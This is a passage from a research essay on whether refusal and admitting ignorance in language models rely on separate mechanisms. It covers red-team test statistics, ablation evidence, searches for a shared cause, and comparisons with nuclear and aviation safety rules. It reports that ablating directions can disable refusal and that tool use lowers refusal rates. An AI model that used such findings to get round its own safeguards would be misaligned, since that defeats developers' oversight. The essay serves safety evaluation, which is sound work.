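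When joint failures are rare, a test may not produce any. If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If no joint failures occur in n trials, the upper limit on the joint failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. He and colleagues derived a general lower limit on the number of trials, which is also 2,995 when the true rate is zero, so no statistical method could reliably support a rate below 0.1% with fewer trials of this kind.

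A safe system will often fail this test if its true joint failure rate is close to the limit. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, each on 3% of attempts. Both then fail on 0.09% of attempts, which is below the 0.1% limit, but 3,000 trials would produce at least one joint failure about 93% of the time. If the true joint rate were 0.01%, that chance would be only 26%.

A record with no joint failures is weak evidence of independence by itself, because two safeguards that share their whole mechanism but almost never fail would produce the same record. It supports a claim about how often both fail, but finding out why still requires testing the mechanisms.

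Correlated prompts weaken the figure further. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that resists one of them will probably resist the rest. If there are m prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 3,000 prompts include 25 per template, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 880 independent trials (3,000/3.4). This raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur notes that this calculation is only approximate when failures are rare.

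Adaptive attacks weaken the evidence from failed prompts even more. An attacker who sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has made only one independent attempt. Thirty such campaigns contain 3,000 prompts but count as 30 trials. If all of them fail, the upper limit on the share of campaigns that would succeed is about 10%. A developer facing persistent attackers needs this figure more than the one for individual prompts.

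### A graded standard

The methods in the earlier sections rule out different kinds of connection, so a claim of independence is stronger when several methods support it. The table lists the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it excludes | What could still connect the behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| The directions differ by more than sampling noise | A single direction that represents both behaviors | Effects of one direction on the other in later layers |
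| Effective ablations of each behavior spare the other | Dependence of either behavior on the parts ablated for the other | Backups, and parts that neither ablation reached |
| Ablating both mechanisms together shows no interaction | One mechanism acting as a backup for the other | Shared parts outside both ablations |
| Neither circuit can do the other's work | Interchangeable signals in circuits that look different | An earlier cause that affects both circuits, such as the persona |
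| Failures are not correlated after controlling for difficulty | A common weakness to the attacks tested | Attacks of other kinds |
| Training that damages one behavior does not damage the other | A connection that this training exploits or creates | Other data or training methods |
| A search for a single cause that disables both finds nothing, but finds planted causes | Common causes of the kind and size the search can detect | Causes outside the search |

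Finding different directions for two behaviors is the weakest evidence of independence, because the behaviors may still interact later in the model's computation. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared safety refusals with political censorship in several models. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.05, but ablating the safety direction also removed the censorship. Two other models showed no such dependence. The paper presents a shared refusal circuit only as a hypothesis.

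Testing for interaction requires an ablation that weakens a behavior without eliminating it, because a second ablation can't lower a rate that is already zero. Suppose a partial ablation lowers admissions of ignorance from 81% to 60%, and disabling refusal alone lowers them by 1 point. If doing both leaves admissions at 59%, the effects are additive. If it leaves them at 30%, the refusal mechanism was probably helping to compensate for the partial ablation.

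Every row needs a margin and a large enough sample. Showing that the remaining failure correlation is within 0.05 of zero takes about 1,100 matched items, even if the estimate is exactly zero. Showing that it is within 0.01 takes about 27,000. The smaller margin may be necessary when failures are rare, because even a slight correlation can then multiply the joint failure rate.

The published evidence on refusing and admitting ignorance does not get far down this table, since the studies disagree even about the first row.

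### Searching for a common cause

The tests that use directions, ablations or circuits start from parts of the model that the researcher has already identified. In a dedicated search, the researcher instead tries to refute the claim that the two behaviors are independent. They choose a class of changes, such as ablating sets of neurons, and a limit on their size, then look for one change that makes the model fail at both behaviors but leaves its unrelated abilities intact. Without that last condition, a change that damaged the whole network would also count.

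The size limit matters because a search can simply combine two separate changes. Suppose the smallest set of neurons that disables refusal has 50 members, and the smallest set that disables admissions of ignorance has 40. A set of 90 that disables both may just be those two sets combined. A set of 55 would be evidence of sharing, because it is too small to contain a separate set for each behavior.

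If the search finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often it finds a common cause that is there. Kaur's method for weighing failed attacks can be used here. Let q₁ be the share of models with a planted common cause in which the search reports one, and q₀ the share of models built without one in which it reports one anyway. An empty search multiplies the odds that a common cause exists by

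(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a search that finds nothing lowers the odds of a common cause by a factor of nine. A researcher who began at 50% would now put the probability at 10%. If q₁ is only 0.3, the probability falls from 50% to about 44%, so the search provides little evidence. Repeating the search helps less than the formula suggests if every run tends to miss the same mechanisms.

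### Models with planted mechanisms

To measure q₁ and q₀, researchers need positive controls, meaning models in which they already know whether two behaviors share a mechanism. They could then run every method in the table on these models and count how often each one misclassifies shared mechanisms as separate and separate mechanisms as shared.

Such models exist for simple tasks. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, nearly all of which implement short programs. Its method compiles each program into a transformer's weights, then trains a more realistic network to carry out the same steps in the same places. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied this method to 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed the paper's checks.

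Makou and colleagues' two-rule models come closer to providing a test of independence, because each contains two mechanisms that direct ablations had shown to be separate. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method detected the separation in all six models, but at 95% confidence, six successes are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. Showing with the same confidence that a method errs less than 5% of the time would take 59 models without an error.

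No published collection seems to do this for two safety behaviors. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest by checking a test of whether a direction lies within a group of moral directions. At the token just before OLMo-3-7B begins its reply, moral directions left out of the group should have scored high, but they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of random directions (0.56). The test probably failed because activations at that token effectively occupy only about 15 dimensions. Since it could not detect moral content there, a low score for the refusal direction at that token would not show that refusal is separate from moral content.

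Testing the methods on models with known mechanisms would be more useful. A researcher could train small models to refuse and to admit ignorance, forcing both decisions through one internal variable in half of them and through two separate variables in the rest. After confirming the design with direct ablations, the researcher should have people who don't know which models are which run the other methods. The methods' error rates might be higher on commercial models, whose mechanisms are probably more tangled, but a method that fails on the small models is unlikely to work on commercial ones.

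### Objections

One objection to claims of independence is that a behavior may not have a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two layers of three neurons, computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. They found many different circuits that reproduced its output perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. If refusal also has many equally good circuits, a researcher can't say which one is its mechanism, or whether that mechanism is separate from another behavior's.

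The definition of independence used here avoids part of this problem because it concerns what happens to one behavior when something disables the other, which a researcher can measure without deciding which explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues mention the option of requiring only that explanations predict a network's behavior or help control it. But a claim of independence must then cover interventions on every circuit behind the disabled behavior. If refusal has ten circuits, ablating one and finding that the model still admits ignorance gives little evidence about the other nine.

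Any two behaviors in a network share some processing. Refusing and admitting ignorance, for example, both depend on the early layers, the dialogue format and the ability to understand a question. A claim of independence can exclude changes that damage these general abilities, and comparisons with an unrelated task can show whether the two behaviors share more than any two tasks would. This narrower claim is reasonable for a researcher studying mechanisms but less reassuring for a developer, because a prompt that the model misunderstands could still defeat both safeguards. The joint failure rate must include such cases even if the claim about mechanisms excludes them.

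The objection I find hardest to answer is that the result may not hold in a new setting.

 

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open models responded to the same harmful requests in conversation and when they could call software tools, for example to query a database or modify a file. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 94% to 10%. Part of the drop occurred even when the tools were visible but the models were told to reply in ordinary prose.

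The models still recognized harm in the tool setting, where a direction computed from conversations separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But the two settings relied on partly different neurons. In all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, Rodríguez and colleagues ablated the neurons most important in each setting. Ablating a setting's own neurons weakened the internal measure of harm there more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. Attention heads did not consistently show the same pattern. The researchers also graded the two settings differently, checking for tool calls in one and using a second model as a judge in the other, so part of the gap in refusal rates may come from the grading.

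An ablation that disables refusal in conversation might leave much of it intact when the model uses tools, and a dissociation found in conversation might not hold during tool use. In practice, researchers can state the tested setting in the claim and repeat the tests wherever the developer relies on both behaviors. This requires a lot of testing, and settings that nobody thought of will still be untested.

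Results may not carry over to larger models. Makou and colleagues found that the share of each circuit's edges that appeared under all five conditions fell from 74% in a model with 70 million parameters to 27% in one with 1.4 billion, although the circuits still performed the same function. Larger models may therefore have more alternative routes for the same computation, and more backups that an ablation can miss. The tests and planted controls should use models as close as possible in size to the one the claim is about.

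### How nuclear and aviation regulators treat independence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts by assuming that a claim that safety systems are independent is false. Under a 1993 policy, a company that wants to use a digital protection system must analyze the accidents in the plant's safety analysis as if a common fault had disabled the system. If the plant would lose a safety function, it needs a different means of performing it, and the company must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable both. In 2023 the Commission also began to accept risk-based arguments.

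Aviation regulators rely more on looking for specific common causes. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that no single failure of a large aircraft's systems be catastrophic. Catastrophic failures must also be extremely improbable, which under its guidance means about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers instead analyze what redundant systems have in common, including location, exposure to events such as a fire or a burst tire, and errors in design or maintenance. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, treats separately written versions of a program only as additional protection, because engineers usually cannot measure how much the differences help.

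AI developers could use both approaches. The search for a common cause resembles the aviation analysis, but nobody has measured how often its methods err on safety behaviors. Developers can use the nuclear approach now, without access to a model's internals. They would assume that the model stops refusing and stops admitting ignorance at the same moment, then check whether something outside the model, such as a separate filter or a limit on what the model can do, would still prevent serious harm.
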